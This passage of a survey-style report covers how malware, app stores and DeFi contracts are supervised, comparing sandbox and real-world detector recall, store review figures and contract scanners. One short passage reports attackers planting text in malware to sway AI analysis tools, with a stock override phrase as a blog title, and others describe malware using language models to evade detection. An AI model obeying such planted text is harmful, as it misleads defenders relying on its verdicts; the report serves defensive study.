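The 17% figure is somewhat generous. Kaya and colleagues had so little endpoint malware that they reported results for the versions of each detector that did best on the test data. A developer with only sandbox traces could not choose versions this way. When they chose versions by sandbox results instead, the best design's recall on real computers was between 7.5% and 14%.

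Every malicious program in the endpoint data had already got past the antivirus company's static checks, so these numbers do not show that static analysis is better. Any of these programs that a behavioural detector finds would otherwise have gone undetected. If static checks catch 95% of all malware, as in the earlier illustration, adding a detector with 49% recall on the rest raises the total to about 97.5%, and one with 17% recall raises it to about 95.9%. Nobody outside the security companies seems able to check the total for a real product. Kaya and colleagues could find fewer than 10% of the endpoint programs in public collections, so they could not test a static detector on the same files.

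The detectors in Kaya and colleagues' study used complete traces, so they could classify a program only after it had finished. A detector that has to stop ransomware before it encrypts anything has less of the trace to use, and the researchers treat their figures as an upper limit for that task.

### Why recall fell

Much of the fall came from the selection of hard cases. When Kaya and colleagues changed the mix of malware in the sandbox test to match the mix found on real computers, recall fell from 93% to 63% with the same detector and sandboxes. About 24% of the malware on real computers belonged to no known family, compared with 5% of the sandbox malware. Even in the sandbox, the detector caught 38% of the malware that belonged to no known family.

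The harmless programs in the endpoint test were also harder to tell from malware. Microsoft published more of them than anyone else, and nearly all of its files were updates for Windows Defender, its antivirus software. These updates make sensitive changes to a computer, as malware does. A detector trained on endpoint traces gave them scores almost two and a half times the average for harmless programs. Few files in the sandbox data would have caused this problem.

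Programs also behave differently on different computers. The launcher for Roblox, a games platform, sometimes downloads game files and sometimes starts a game, depending on what the user clicks. In one sandbox it downloaded files. In the other it wrote a log and stopped, probably because it had no internet connection. Neither sandbox recorded it starting a game, so a detector trained on those traces had no example of the launcher's main function.

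A sandbox's own set-up can also mislead a detector. In one sandbox, about 3% of the programs left a trace involving a particular Spotify file, and all of those programs were malicious. On real computers, the same trace appeared only in harmless programs. The trace probably came from software installed on that sandbox, and a detector could score well in the laboratory by treating it as a sign of malware. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 features like this.

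Some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and stops if it finds them. Dambra and colleagues cite measurements in which 40% to 80% of modern malware used at least one technique for evading analysis. Their countermeasures included a tool that handles common evasive techniques, and they then used another program to check that malware could not identify their sandbox.

Evasion can make a detector look better than it is. Programs that stop early leave very short traces, which in the sandbox data usually came from malware, so the detectors learned to treat short traces as suspicious. On real computers, the malware had no sandbox to evade, and short traces were no more likely to be malicious than others.

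Kaya and colleagues trained the detectors to give similar verdicts on different traces of the same program, so that they would rely less on the environment. They also matched the mix of malware families in the sandbox training data to the endpoint mix, and replaced the yes-or-no labels in the endpoint training data with a score based on how many antivirus products had flagged each program. Together these changes produced the modest gains in the table. More endpoint data would probably help, since recall rose from 35% to 41% to 46% as they trained on a quarter, half and all of the endpoint data they had. They doubt that more data alone would raise recall to the sandbox figure.

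The endpoint traces are from 2018, come from one company's customers and leave out network activity, so the exact percentages may not apply today. But the causes remain, and any supervisor who tests a behavioural detector on easy cases in a uniform laboratory is likely to overestimate how well it works.

### Concept drift

Detectors also get worse with age because the programs they judge gradually change, which is called concept drift. As new malware families replace old ones, the patterns a detector learned in training become less reliable. Kaya and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance fell by more than 50% in two years.

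The move from sandbox to endpoint is a different problem with a similar effect. The loss is immediate and affects harmless programs as well as malicious ones. Kaya and colleagues tried a tool that rejects traces unlike those in the training data. When they set it to reject 10% of sandbox traces, it rejected 53% of malware traces and 39% of harmless traces from real computers. At a stricter setting, it rejected more than two-thirds of the malware traces, and recall on the rest was still only 26%.

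The usual response to concept drift is to keep retraining the classifier. When Vhito and colleagues added new malware to a classifier in eleven steps, its accuracy fell by only 0.65 percentage points, but their files were correctly labelled from the start. In real use, somebody has to find out which new programs are malicious, and Kaya and colleagues note that VirusTotal's verdicts on a new file take about a year to settle. Many malware samples stop working within days, long before the verdicts settle.

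### AI systems that analyse malware

When automated tools cannot classify a file, a security company may ask an expert to reverse-engineer it, which means working out what the program does from its compiled form. This is slow and expensive, and AI systems can now do some of it. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) finds that such systems commonly work on decompiled code, which is readable source code reconstructed from the compiled file.

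Microsoft announced Project Ire, a system that identifies malware autonomously, in August 2025. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, the system first identifies the file type and the parts worth examining. It then maps the possible paths through the program and uses a language model to summarise the important functions one at a time. It adds each finding to a record of evidence, and a separate tool checks the final report against that record. In one case, the system interpreted some code as a defence against analysis, and the tool marked the claim as unsupported. Project Ire mostly reads code, but it can also use sandboxes, so it does not belong entirely to either method.

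In Microsoft's tests, it had a recall of 83% and a precision of 98% on publicly available Windows drivers (programs that let Windows control hardware). On nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's automated tools had been able to classify, its recall was 26%, with a precision of 89% and a false-positive rate of 4%.

The 89% precision depends heavily on where the files came from. Microsoft's three figures imply that more than half of them were malicious. If only 2% were malware, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 12%. Such a system could be useful for files waiting for expert review, but its error rate would make it poorly suited to scanning everything on a computer.

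Project Ire's recall on the hard files looks similar to the low figures Kaya and colleagues found for behavioural detectors. The files and thresholds were different, so these numbers don't show which approach is better. In both cases, though, malware that had survived earlier checks was much harder to catch than malware from a public collection.

The hard files were also newer than the training data of Project Ire's language models. This matters because an AI system can solve a published reverse-engineering puzzle by recalling somebody's solution instead of analysing the program (*Reveree*, 2026). AI models have improved considerably since Microsoft's tests, but the company's later project description, *Project Ire*, repeats the driver results without giving newer ones. It also says that the system will become part of Defender.

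There is little other evidence. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, lists only two papers on malware detection. One describes a system that combines static analysis, sandbox runs and information about known threats. The other describes an attack system that altered malicious Android apps while keeping them working, and succeeded 97% of the time after an average of three attempts.

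Attackers can also put text in malware to influence the AI tools that analyse it. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, counted 84 such samples and found that the most effective versions swayed about 35% of test runs.

### Malware that consults a language model

Some malware now contacts a language model while it runs. Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* describes PromptSteal, which the Russian hacking group APT28 has used to steal data. PromptSteal asks a model on a public service to write short Windows commands, then runs them. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) reports that PromptFlux uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code, which could make a signature out of date within hours.

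More recent malware leaves more of the decisions to the model. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that CLOSEDQUORUM queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes attackers increasingly using groups of autonomous AI agents.

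PromptSteal's commands, like the weather app's downloaded instructions, arrive only while the program is running, so an inspector cannot read them in its file. But the program still needs code to contact the model and ask for something, and an inspector may be able to spot that code. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) describes CAIRN, an open-source tool built by the security research group Cisco Talos, as a way for defenders to hunt for malware that uses AI. A call to a language model does not prove that a program is malicious, since many ordinary apps make the same kind of call.

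## What do app stores catch before release, and what do they miss?

App stores reject millions of submissions a year, mostly for reasons other than malice, but some harmful programs still pass review and stay available for months. Nobody knows what share of harmful programs gets through. The most detailed measurements come from the Chrome Web Store, Google's marketplace for extensions (small programs that add features to a browser), because outside researchers can download its catalogue and see which extensions Google later removed.

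### How Apple and Google review an app

App stores start their review by checking the developer. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company rejected more than 138,000 developer enrolments in 2025. Google verifies developers on its Play store so that somebody identifiable is accountable for every app.

Automated checks come next. Before developers submit an app, Google's tools warn them about common faults such as a broken privacy policy link. Google also runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes. Apple's software scans for malicious patterns, compares apps with one another and flags suspicious changes in updates.

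Other checks involve running the app. Apple's reviewers try apps themselves, so a developer whose app needs an account has to give them access. Software can do this too. *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini, 2021) describes how the security company NortonLifeLock examines Android apps. Its systems trace how private data could flow through the code, then operate the app's screens in a sandbox and record its network traffic.

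Both stores also employ human reviewers, and both now use AI to direct them to the submissions that most need attention.

Google rechecks apps after release, and Play Protect, the security software built into Android, scans apps on users' phones, including those from outside Google's store. But detecting a harmful app does not always remove it. Other companies' security apps on Android can only warn the user, and Shen and colleagues found that harmful apps stayed on phones for an average of 24 days after detection. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) reports that recent versions of Chrome go further and disable any installed extension that Google has labelled as malware.

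### What the official figures leave out

These are the companies' totals for 2025:

| | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before release | 2,093,244 submissions | over 1.75 million apps |
| Removed after release | 166,899 apps | no total given |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | over 80,000 |

The first row does not compare like with like, because Apple counts submissions and a developer may submit the same app several times.

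Apple rejected 23% of the submissions it reviewed, but few of those were malware. Nearly two-thirds of the rejections were for breaking rules in the "Performance" section of its guidelines, which covers problems such as crashes and unfinished apps. Apple later approved 387,087 of the submissions it had first rejected. It rejected only about 22,000 submissions, roughly one in 400, for hidden or undocumented features. Apple also removed 72,271 apps because they were outdated, in addition to the 90,608 it removed for fraud.

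Developers appealed against 26,305 app removals during the year, and Apple restored 423 apps. That suggests few removals were mistakes, although Apple was judging its own decisions and some developers may not have appealed.

No such figure exists for the harmful apps that Apple approved. A store that stopped 100,000 harmful apps in a year would publish the same number whether it missed 5,000 others (95% recall) or 100,000 others (50% recall).

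*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) reports that WebEval, Google's detection system for Chrome extensions, caught 96.5% of malicious extensions. Over three years Google found 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all submissions. But the 96.5% can count only malware that somebody eventually recognised, so the true rate would be lower if any went undetected.

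### Harmful programs that passed review

Researchers have measured how long harmful programs stayed in the stores, using different starting points:

| Study | Programs | What the researchers timed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno and colleagues | Chrome extensions removed as malware | Release of the offending version to removal | 282 days (median) |
| Hsu and colleagues | Chrome extensions removed as malware | Last update to removal | 380 days (average) |
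| Shen and colleagues | Harmful Android apps on Google Play | First to last installation seen on monitored phones | 77 days (average) |

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) describes an extreme case of long-lived malware. An extension called TeleApp received its last update in December 2013, and Google identified it as malware in June 2022, eight and a half years later. The 10,426 malicious extensions in the paper's data had about 280 million users in total, counting a person once for each malicious extension they installed.

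Jagpal and colleagues reported that Google removed half of all malicious extensions within 25 minutes of their creation. Moreno and colleagues downloaded the catalogue once a day, so they would have missed nearly all of those. Their 282-day figure describes the malware that survived the first checks, so it doesn't show that Google is slow to catch most malware.

Shen and colleagues found that harmful apps stayed on other Android stores for an average of 34 days, against 77 on Google Play. This is weak evidence that those stores act faster, because the researchers could see an app only when somebody installed it on a phone with Norton's software. An app with few users would therefore seem to disappear early.

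User ratings rarely expose a harmful extension. Hsu and colleagues found that more than half of the malicious extensions had no ratings, and the rest had a median rating of 4.997 out of 5, almost the same as harmless ones. Antivirus products were little better. Moreno and colleagues searched VirusTotal for 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them, and only 83 had been flagged by any antivirus product. Google's labels are not perfect either. The researchers could find no clear reason for the label on 29 of 90 popular extensions that were labelled as malware but missing from VirusTotal.

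Security companies sometimes find malicious apps that a store missed. Bitdefender's *Hundreds of Malicious Google Play-Hosted Apps Bypassed Android 13 Security With Ease* describes an advertising fraud whose apps had more than 60 million downloads. In other cases, the harm shows up on another company's service. *Malicious Browser Extensions at Scale* (DeKoven, Savage and colleagues, 2017) describes how Facebook and its users traced suspicious account behaviour to browser extensions. With the users' permission, Facebook scanned their browsers for installed extensions and reported the harmful ones to browser and antivirus companies.

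Google could have found many of the offending extensions by comparing them with ones it had already removed. Moreno and colleagues grouped extensions by the similarity of their code and their behaviour in a sandbox. In groups where Google had removed at least one member, 86% of the extensions had appeared after the first one that Google removed. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot extensions with the same background code. Google removed three of them for breaking its rules, one each in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in the meantime.

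However, the 86% covers all rule-breaking, much of it trivial. Most of the extensions in the largest groups only put a new picture on the browser's blank page, and Google did not ban near-duplicates of this kind until June 2021. The grouping method also judged only about 83% of test pairs correctly.

Detecting new malware from its code is harder. Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025), in *It's not Easy*, trained three classifiers on the code and descriptions of known extensions. In the laboratory, the classifiers reached 98% accuracy and wrongly flagged under 2% of harmless extensions. They then flagged more than 1,000 of the 35,462 extensions that were live in the store and had appeared or changed in 2023. The researchers checked about a fifth of those flagged by hand and confirmed 68 as malicious, so at most about a third of the flags they checked were correct.

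The base rate explains part of this. A false-positive rate of 2% would produce about 700 false alarms in a collection of that size. Further tests showed that concept drift also affected the classifiers. Still, the 68 extensions had more than 13 million users, and Google had approved all of them.

### Why an approval goes out of date

In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps whose developers had altered them to commit financial fraud after Apple approved them as ordinary games or utilities, such as calculators. iClarified's *Apple Blocked $2.2 Billion in Fraudulent App Store Transactions in 2025* (2026) cites Freecash as a recent example of an app removed for this tactic. All 59,000 are probably among the 90,608 apps that Apple removed for fraud. If so, nearly two-thirds of those apps had changed after approval.

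Stores can also review updates, and Apple rejected nearly 800,000 of them during the year. But a program's past good behaviour doesn't guarantee that its next version will be safe, because someone else may have written it. *Hulk* (Kapravelos, Grier and colleagues, 2014) cites reports of criminals buying popular extensions to send malicious updates to their existing users.

Other changes never pass through the store, so reviewing every update would not catch them. An app may download extra code after release, or it may contain all its code from the start and wait for instructions from a server, like the weather app that fetched a file every morning.

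Stores can forbid the first of these. Manifest V3, the current format for Chrome extensions, requires developers to put all their code in the package that Google reviews. This applies the idea of accepting only programs in a form that an inspector can check. A server can still control which of the approved functions run, and when. The format has not kept malware out either, since 40% of the malicious extensions that Moreno and colleagues examined, excluding wallpaper extensions, already used it.

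### Running everything in the store

Before that format existed, Kapravelos and colleagues used a system called Hulk to run 48,332 Chrome extensions and record what each one did. More than 3,000 of them loaded code from the internet while running, so nobody could have judged those extensions fully from their files.

It was hard to get an extension to do anything, because one that steals passwords from a particular bank's website will do nothing on a news page. Hulk therefore first searched each extension's code and its manifest, the file that declares what the extension needs, for web addresses that might trigger it. It then visited those addresses, along with popular sites that malware often targets.

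Hulk also opened pages called HoneyPages. When an extension searched a HoneyPage for a particular element, such as a frame that might hold an advertisement, the page created that element. Finally, Hulk sent each extension notices that the browser was visiting the million most popular websites, one after another, without loading them. This step took less than ten seconds per extension on average.

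Throughout the test, Hulk logged the extension's calls to the browser, the code it added to pages and its network traffic. Hulk then used a set of rules to classify the extension. For example, stealing a password counted as malicious, while adding code from another website to a page counted only as suspicious.

| Verdict | Extensions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 130 | 0.3% |
| Suspicious | 4,712 | 9.7% |
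| Benign | 43,490 | 90.0% |

Hulk caught 56 extensions that prevented users from uninstalling them, 39 that took passwords from forms and 23 that recorded keystrokes. Another extension, with 1.8 million users, replaced the advertisements on web pages with its own. Hulk's rules also misclassified at least one extension. No Tab Left Behind, which had eight users, allowed only one open tab at a time, so it closed the settings page that Hulk had opened, and Hulk wrongly flagged it as preventing its own removal.

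The "suspicious" group is a bigger problem for a supervisor, because it holds 36 extensions for every malicious one and somebody has to examine them. Nearly half were labelled suspicious partly because a web server returned an error. The extension might have been trying to fetch more code from a page that no longer existed, which would have left its trace incomplete. Kapravelos and colleagues had no independent list of malicious extensions, so they could not calculate recall. They accept that Hulk may have failed to trigger some harmful behaviour.

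Outside developers can add functions called skills to Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, and Google had a similar market. A skill's code usually runs on a server that researchers cannot inspect, but they can test the skill by talking to it. For *SkillExplorer*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2020) built a system that worked out what to say to start a skill, interpreted its questions and made up suitable answers. The system held conversations with 30,801 skills, 28,904 from Amazon's market and 1,897 from Google's.

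The tests found 1,141 skills (3.7%) that asked for private information without following the markets' rules. More alarmingly, 68 skills kept listening after the user had told them to stop. All of these skills were publicly available at the time. As with Hulk, the totals include only behaviour that the tests triggered.

### Limiting what a program can do

Permissions let a supervisor use inspection for a different purpose. If the weather app is written to send its user's contacts to the author on 1 March, but the user has never given it access to them, the phone will block the request on that or any other day, without anyone having to find the trigger or guess what the author intended.

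The reviewer's job is then to compare the access an app requests with what its stated purpose requires. A weather app may reasonably request the phone's location but not its contacts. Google says that in 2025 it prevented more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data. For Chrome extensions, the manifest lists the browser functions and websites the extension requests access to, and the browser enforces the list.

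Developers tend to ask for too much. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, point to earlier research on Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa skills, which reached this conclusion in all three markets. They connect it with enforcement: an app cannot use anything it has not requested. A developer who asks for too little ends up with a broken app, whereas asking for too much may cost nothing. (In marketplaces for AI agent skills, where the nearest equivalent restricts nothing, they found the opposite error to be more common.)

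Permission requests can be so broad that they hardly limit an extension. Of the 18,313 extensions in the Hulk data that listed the websites they would access, 7,319 requested every site with an unencrypted web address.

Excessive requests also make it harder to spot malware by its permissions. Kapravelos and colleagues were surprised to find little difference between the permissions requested by benign extensions and by the rest. Hsu and colleagues found a difference in number, with a median of four browser functions for malicious extensions and one for benign ones, but the functions were mostly the same. For example, an ad blocker and an extension that spies on its user may both need to read every page.

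Permissions can matter more than code. Hsu and colleagues describe a malicious extension and a harmless one, G-Eye, with identical code. G-Eye was harmless because it lacked two permissions that the harmful part of the code needed to run. A later update could have made G-Eye malicious by changing only the manifest. A supervisor who relies on permissions therefore has to review a program again whenever it requests a new one.

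### Does review work mainly by identifying developers?

Google's own account of its success gives much of the credit to deterrence. It argues that identity checks, compulsory testing and early automated checks discourage people from submitting harmful apps in the first place. The totals have certainly fallen. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* compares them with earlier years:

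| Year | Apps blocked | Developer accounts banned |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.28 million | 333,000 |
| 2024 | 2.36 million | 158,000 |
| 2025 | 1.75 million | 80,000 |

Deterrence could explain the fall in these numbers, but they would also fall if Google had become worse at recognising harmful apps or had changed its rules. People who decide not to submit an app leave no record, so we cannot tell from the totals whether deterrence was the cause.

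Some of those people may go elsewhere. In 2025 Play Protect identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play. Shen and colleagues found 3,553 harmful apps that moved to another store after removal, although they generally did not last as long there. Deterring criminals from one store protects that store's customers more than it protects everyone else. Google is now extending developer verification to the rest of Android.

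A small number of developers produce a large share of the malware, which is a better reason to think that identity matters. Hsu and colleagues found 30 developers who had each published more than 100 malicious extensions. Closing one such account early could prevent more harm than a large improvement in code scanning.

Identity checks at enrolment are not enough to keep out dishonest developers. Apple refused about 138,000 enrolments in 2025 but also closed 192,702 existing accounts for fraud, so many dishonest developers had passed the check that year or earlier. Apple could identify them only after they did something that revealed their dishonesty. Bans deter only developers who expect to be caught, so deterrence depends on detection.

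A store can also leave developers active after repeatedly catching them breaking its rules. Google's policy is to suspend such developers, but Moreno and colleagues found 663 accounts with several removals that still had extensions available that appeared to break the rules. In data from Hsu and colleagues, one developer had 1,041 extensions removed for malware and still had 434 in the store.

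## What has supervision of decentralised finance shown about code and transactions?

In decentralised finance (DeFi), smart contracts run trading, lending and similar services. Thieves and fraudsters have taken billions of dollars from its users. Because the contracts and transactions are both public, researchers can compare code inspection with transaction monitoring more closely than they can in an app store. Code inspection can give earlier warning than monitoring. A theft can begin and end within one transaction, so the attacker's code may be the only sign of it beforehand. But automated scanners have missed most of the flaws that thieves exploited, and some frauds need no suspicious code.

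### A public record of code and behaviour

On a blockchain such as Ethereum, anyone can download the bytecode of every contract and a dated list of every transaction, so failures are public, whereas nobody knows how many harmful apps Apple has approved. In *SoK*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) used this record to study 181 DeFi incidents between April 2018 and April 2022. They found total losses of at least $3.24 billion over those four years.

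Contracts are also easier to test than most programs. *Decentralised Finance* (2023), an analysis by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, points out that the result of running a contract depends only on the state of the blockchain at that moment. An investigator can therefore repeat an old transaction on a private copy of the blockchain and get the same result, whereas malware often behaves differently from one computer to the next.

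Published source code is much scarcer than bytecode. Ansaldi Oliva and Hassan (2020), whom ESMA cites, estimated that only 2.2% of contracts had it, although those contracts received more than 70% of the transactions sent to contracts. People who write contracts to rob others almost never publish the source, so anyone looking for such contracts has to work from bytecode.

### Sorting contracts by their words

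A regulator facing millions of contracts may first want to know what kinds there are. ESMA treated the published source code of just under 300,000 contracts, deployed between 2017 and 2023, as ordinary text and applied a topic model, a statistical method for finding words that tend to occur together.

The model that ESMA used, Latent Dirichlet Allocation, makes three assumptions, which ESMA set out in slides for a webinar. A topic is a list of words with a probability for each, a document is a mixture of topics, and every word in the document comes from one of those topics. The probability of finding word *w* in contract *c* is then a sum over the topics *k*:

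P(*w* | *c*) = Σₖ P(*w* | *k*) × P(*k* | *c*)

Suppose that a contract is 70% about tokens and 30% about wallets, and that "transfer" makes up 5% of the words in the token topic and 1% in the wallet topic. The model would predict that "transfer" makes up 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 1% = 3.8% of the contract's words. The model searches for the topics and mixtures that best fit the words in all the contracts, without being given the topics in advance.

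Somebody does have to choose how many topics there should be. ESMA tried different numbers and measured each result with a coherence score, which is higher when the contracts within a topic resemble one another and the topics differ. The score rose steeply up to five topics and then levelled off, so ESMA settled on five. Its analysts read about 200 contracts from each group and gave the groups names:

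| Category | What its contracts mainly do |
|---|---|
| Financial | Gather and redistribute money |
| Operational | Manage execution and memory |
| Token | Create and manage tokens |
| Wallet | Manage balances, fees and permissions |
| Infrastructure | Process data and signatures for other contracts |

These categories are useful for tracking the whole population of contracts. In 2017 and 2018, most new contracts were financial, and many sold new tokens to raise money for a project. In the second wave, from late 2020 to January 2023, the mix was much more varied. ESMA can also categorise a new contract as soon as its author deploys it, before anyone has used it.

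A contract's category gives very little information about whether the contract is safe. Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money, share the financial category with lotteries and ordinary fundraising because all three gather and redistribute money. ESMA does not try to infer why anyone deployed a contract.

Even a large difference in behaviour can disappear from the model's input. ESMA describes a contract that claimed to charge a constant fee of 3%. The first line below would have done that, but the contract contained the second:

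```
fees = 100/33
fees += 100/33
```

Solidity drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers, so 100/33 is 3 and the first line sets the fee to 3%. The second adds three percentage points each time somebody uses the contract, so the tenth user would pay 30%. ESMA removed all punctuation and symbols from source code when preparing it for the topic model, which would make these two lines identical. A careful reader could spot the plus sign, but could not tell from the line alone whether the author had made a typo or meant to cheat.

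### Flawed contracts and the tools that look for them

Supervisors need different detectors for flawed contracts and hostile ones. A flawed contract contains an honest author's mistake, which someone else exploits. A hostile contract is designed to take other people's money and works as its author intended. A scanner that looks for mistakes may therefore find nothing wrong with a well-written hostile contract.

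Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, tested how well scanners find the mistakes that attackers exploit. They took 127 attacks from the incidents that Zhou and colleagues had collected, leaving out incidents with causes such as stolen passwords. These attacks had cost $2.3 billion. They ran five tools on the exploited contracts, giving each tool up to an hour per contract.

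Solhint checks source code for risky coding practices, and Slither follows how data and control move through the code. Mythril and Oyente use symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and works out which values would lead down each path. ConFuzzius is a fuzzer, a dynamic tool that runs the contract with many generated inputs and checks for problems.

| Tool | Attacks of a type it checks for | Attacks it could have prevented |
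|---|---|---|
| Slither | 20 | 11 |
| Mythril | 24 | 1 |
| Solhint | 25 | 0 |
| ConFuzzius | 22 | 0 |
| Oyente | 20 | 0 |
| All five together | 32 | 11 |

Only 32 of the 127 attacks exploited a type of flaw that any of the tools looks for. The tools found the flaw in 11 of those, which had cost nearly $150 million. All 11 were cases of reentrancy, a mistake that allows someone to withdraw the same money repeatedly:

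1. The attacker's contract asks the victim contract to return a deposit.
2. The victim sends the money, which gives the attacker's contract a turn to run.
3. The attacker's contract uses its turn to ask for the deposit again.
4. The victim has not yet updated its records, so it pays again.

In every reentrancy flaw, the contract pays out before it updates its records. A tool can check for that order without information about the contract's purpose. The data included 13 reentrancy attacks, and the tools did well on this one flaw.

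Scanners could not detect the two most common types of flaw. In 42 attacks the contract lacked logic or a check that it should have had, and in 29 the attacker manipulated a price that the contract relied on. For example, a lending contract might take the price of a token from a small market. An attacker can borrow a large sum, push the price up by buying the token, and then use the overpriced tokens as security for a loan that they never repay. Every contract involved follows its code, and a scanner can't recognise the problem because nothing in the code shows that the lender did not mean to trust such a price.

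Some tools let the developer write down a rule, such as "total loans never exceed the value of the collateral", and then search for a way to break it. Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that these tools could have prevented 47 of the attacks, worth $1.1 billion. They did not run any of the tools on the attacked contracts, so the estimate assumes that somebody would have thought of the right rule.

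The five scanners also raised many alarms about code that no attacker had exploited. For reentrancy alone, they produced 71 such reports, alongside 11 that matched real attacks. Chaliasos and colleagues argue that most of these alarms were false or harmless, because the contracts held millions of dollars and thieves had a strong incentive to exploit any real flaw. They also surveyed 22 professional auditors, and about three-quarters of those who answered spent no more than a fifth of their time on security tools. Auditors cared more about avoiding false alarms and developers about avoiding missed flaws, which makes sense because auditors have to go through the reports.

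None of the five tools uses a language model, so these results do not show what current AI systems can find. A language model can look for places where a project's code disagrees with its documentation, which is the kind of comparison needed to find a missing check.

Human code review seems to help. Zhou and colleagues matched attacks against a list of DeFi projects and found that thieves had successfully attacked 23 of 563 audited projects (4%) and 33 of 213 unaudited ones (15%). The comparison is rough because projects that pay for an audit may be more careful in other ways. A separate statistical analysis in the same paper found no strong evidence that audits and pause switches reduced the harm from an attack.

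Finding a flaw is most useful before deployment, because many contract authors cannot send out a corrected version afterwards, as an app developer can within days. *SEASONED* (2025) argues that scanners cannot prevent attacks on contracts already in use, because nobody can change their code and the flaw stays open to anyone who finds it. This is slightly too strong, since some authors include a switch that pauses the contract, and others divide a service between contracts so that they can replace one part.

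### Thefts completed in one transaction

Monitoring seems well suited to flaws that scanners miss, because a theft that exploits a missing check still moves money in ways the contract's author never intended. Eshghie, Artho and colleagues (2024) built such a monitor in *HighGuard*. A developer first draws a diagram of the actions a contract allows, who may take them and in what order. The monitor then translates each transaction into an action on the diagram and reports any that the diagram forbids.

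One of their examples is an escrow contract, which holds a buyer's money until a sale is complete. In the trace of one attack, somebody placed money in escrow, the receiver approved its release, and somebody withdrew it without the sender's approval, so the monitor flagged the withdrawal. HighGuard detected all 54 attacks in the researchers' tests and raised no false alarms. However, the researchers had planted the flaws themselves in contracts for which they had already drawn correct diagrams. A real developer who forgot a check in the code might also forget it in the diagram.

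HighGuard is also limited by timing, because it reads transactions as they join the blockchain, when they are already final. A transaction can contain a long series of steps across many contracts, and either all of the steps take effect or none do. This protects honest users from being left with half a trade, but it also protects thieves. A thief can borrow money, manipulate a price, empty a contract and repay the loan in one transaction. If any step fails, the blockchain cancels them all and the thief loses only the fee. A monitor that reads completed transactions has no evidence of such a theft until the money has gone.

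A monitor can act sooner if the developer builds it into the contract, because it can then cancel a transaction that breaks a rule. But every user then pays gas for the extra instructions, so Eshghie and colleagues kept their monitor outside the contract.

Another option is to read transactions before they take effect. A transaction normally waits in a public queue, called the mempool, until somebody adds it to the blockchain. A defender who spots a theft in the queue can offer a higher fee to have a protective transaction processed first. But attackers can avoid the queue by sending their transactions privately to the people who assemble blocks. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *LookAhead*, found that 80 of 142 attacks on Ethereum used a private service. The share rose from 44% in the first half of 2022 to 78% in the second half of 2023.

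Monitoring after the event can still limit the damage if an attack continues over several transactions and somebody reacts quickly. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, 87 of 183 victims could pause their service in an emergency, but only 51 of them did so within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour.

### Reading the attacker's contract before its first use

Most attackers give some warning, because they need their own contract to carry out all the steps. They usually deploy it in one transaction and call it in a later one. Zhou and colleagues found a gap between the two in 103 attacks (56%). In the rest, the attacker either used no contract or deployed one and attacked in the same transaction.

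Nothing harmful happens during the gap, so a monitor that checks for suspicious payments will find nothing. But the attacker's bytecode is already public, and a defender who can read it quickly may be able to work out what is coming. The gap averaged one hour for attacks that exploited the design of a financial service rather than coding errors. The longest gap in the data was about 25 days.

Zhou and colleagues tried to recognise these contracts simply by comparing them with ones from earlier attacks. They removed the constants from each contract's bytecode, split the remaining instructions into overlapping groups of five, and measured what share of the groups two contracts had in common. Of 155 attackers' contracts, 23 exactly matched another one, but always one from the same incident, so the matches would not have helped to predict a new incident. With a looser standard of 80% similarity,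 only 18 contracts resembled one from a different incident, and an attacker could reduce that number further by adding useless instructions.

LookAhead, the system that Ren and colleagues built, looks for more general signs. They gathered 375 contracts that attackers had used on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, a similar blockchain, and compared them with contracts that at least ten different addresses had used, which they assumed to be harmless. The differences were striking:

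| Feature | Attackers' contracts | Other contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Source code published | 1.6% | over 85% |
| Deployed with money from an anonymous source | over 70% | about 10% |
| Contains code for receiving a flash loan | over 60% | under 1% |
| Calls functions that handle tokens | almost all | under 10% |

LookAhead combines features like these with a language-processing model that reads a condensed version of the bytecode, showing which functions call which other contracts. It assesses each contract before the contract runs, but it uses more than the code. Two of its three most important features were whether the author had published the source code and whether the money for deployment came from an anonymous source. The funding feature comes from earlier transactions on the blockchain.

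Ren and colleagues trained LookAhead on older contracts and tested it on the most recent fifth, where it had a recall of 87%, a precision of 93% and a false-positive rate of 0.16%. Analysing a contract took about 11 seconds on average, and in 93% of cases the analysis would have finished before the attack began.

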